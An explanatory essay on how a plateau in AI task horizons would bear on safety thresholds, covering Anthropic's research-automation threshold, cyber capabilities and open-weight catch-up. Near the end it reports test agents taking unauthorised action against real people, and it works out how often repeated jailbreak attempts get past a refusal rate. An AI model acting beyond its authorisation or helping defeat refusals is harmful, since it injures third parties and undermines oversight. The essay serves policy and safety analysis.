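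| Attacking small, poorly defended networks | No | Already reached in simulations | Hardly any |
| Attacking fully hardened targets | Possibly | Not shown in Irregular's tests | Some delay, less for attackers who can try many times |
| Helping novices with biological weapons | No, a person runs the project | Modest, uncertain benefit from mid-2025 models | Hardly any from shorter horizons alone |
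| Self-replication | Not if copies spread quickly | Component skills improving | Uncertain |
| Speeding up AI research | No | Already reached | Help continues but stops improving |
| Fully automating AI research | Probably | Not reached | Longest delay |

### A speed limit and a skill limit

AI companies set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. Time horizons are part of the evidence used to assess research automation. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's external review of that argument, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), refers to METR's own horizon estimates.

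Anthropic sets its threshold for research automation at two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that by that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

Such a threshold is hard for outsiders to check. In its August risk report, Anthropic placed itself below the threshold, but METR, which also saw a private version, judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Zvi reports that Cotra, who has read METR's report and Anthropic's policy, thinks the company already seems to have crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report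 on where the company stands, along with new security measures, in the weeks after 5 November.

A threshold based on the speed of progress would work badly in a plateau. If Anthropic's progress stopped for a year, its recent pace would fall below the threshold, but its models would be just as capable and just as worth stealing. The company could then drop its safeguards even though the danger hadn't fallen. OpenAI's cyber threshold avoids this problem because it is based on what a model can do, which doesn't change when progress slows.

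### More time, but not for everything

If AI companies' internal models also plateaued, companies and governments would have more time to prepare for automated research. Before handing more of their research to AI, companies could test whether monitoring catches agents that misbehave over long projects, and give outside evaluators more access. A plateau in public benchmark results alone wouldn't justify delaying these preparations, because the strongest models may be internal.

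A plateau wouldn't justify weaker safeguards on dangerous abilities that AI already has, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Those abilities would also keep spreading. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held and closed models stopped improving, open models would catch up in about half a year. People can run open models without the monitoring and account bans that companies apply to their own services.

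Existing safeguards also have to withstand repeated attempts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of 30 attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. OpenAI adds monitoring and stricter limits for high-risk accounts, which make it harder to keep trying.

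Some of the danger comes from agents that nobody asked to do harm. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A week-long horizon is more than enough for incidents like this, so companies would still need to restrict and monitor their agents during a plateau.

Defenders would benefit from a plateau too, because they could use the same models to find and fix flaws while attackers' models stopped improving. In time, this might make some safeguards unnecessary. Relaxing them would require tests showing that models fail against the systems people actually use, even with many attempts and a large budget.
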